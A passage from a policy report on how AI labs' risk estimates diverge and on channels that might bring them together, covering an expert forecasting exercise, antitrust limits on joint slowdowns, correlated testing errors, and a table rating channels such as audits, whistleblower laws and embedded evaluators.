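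Neither group moved substantially towards the other. The worried group's final median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of that gap. But when asked about a broader set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%, so much of their disagreement was about timing and the kind of harm.

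This result is discouraging for efforts to bring labs' estimates together through meetings, because the participants had time, good arguments and no products to sell. However, researchers at rival labs may hold less extreme views than the participants did, and the exercise took place before the incidents of 2026, which gave people more evidence to discuss. Labs could still use such exercises to agree in advance on which test results should make them slow down, even if they never agreed on a probability.

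### Competition law and shared mistakes

US antitrust law restricts how labs can act on what they learn from each other. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay products could fall under it. A safety motive may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected this as a justification for restricting competition.

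The legal risk varies greatly between channels. Sharing evidence of a dangerous flaw carries much less risk than agreeing on a maximum speed, and a lab that publishes its own figures, as OpenAI did, hasn't agreed to anything. Companies can also lobby the government together, even for rules that would limit competition, which is one practical advantage of addressing a petition to Washington. A law requiring every lab to slow down would largely remove this risk, because the labs would be obeying it instead of making a private agreement.

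Channels that work well carry a different risk, that every lab could make the same mistake. Suppose each of two labs has a 20% chance of missing a hidden fault that affects both their models. The chance that both miss it is 4% if they use independent tests and share the results, but 20% if they share a single test. OpenAI writes in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it helped found the Appia Foundation to turn international standards into practical assessments. Common standards make labs easier to compare, but they could make shared mistakes more likely if labs stopped running their own tests.

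Agreement about risk can also make a race more dangerous if the labs agree on the wrong figure. In the two-lab race, if discussion brought both labs to the true value of 0.6, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 43% to 33%. If the cautious lab instead adopted the aggressive lab's estimate, both would go at full speed and the risk would rise to 60%.

The table rates each channel against the three effects of sorting. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence above, since nobody has measured how much any channel offsets sorting.

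| Channel | Dissent at the aggressive lab | Gap between risk estimates | Employee restraint | Can the aggressive lab refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job changes | Adds dissent if worried people join | May narrow it | Helps if recruits would refuse orders | Yes, by not hiring them |
| Conferences and friendships | No direct effect | May narrow it slowly | Little effect | Only in part |
| Joint petitions | Make existing dissent visible | Little effect | May help people act together | It can discourage signing |
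| Whistleblower laws | May help keep dissenters | Little direct effect | Strengthen it for those covered | No |
| Labs testing each other's models | No effect | May narrow it and reduce distrust | Little effect | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum | No effect | May narrow it among safety leads | Little effect | Yes, by staying out |
| Embedded evaluators | Add some outside dissent | Could narrow it if they publish freely | Help if staff can speak to them | Yes, unless a law requires them |
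| Published loss figures | No effect | Little effect | No effect without an agreed limit | Yes |
| Audits required by law | No direct effect | May narrow it | May give staff evidence | No, but it can lobby against them |
| Incident investigations | May make staff more worried | Probably narrow it | Give staff evidence | Often not, if outsiders find the damage |
| Structured disagreement | No effect | Barely narrowed it in the 2023 exercise | No effect | Yes |
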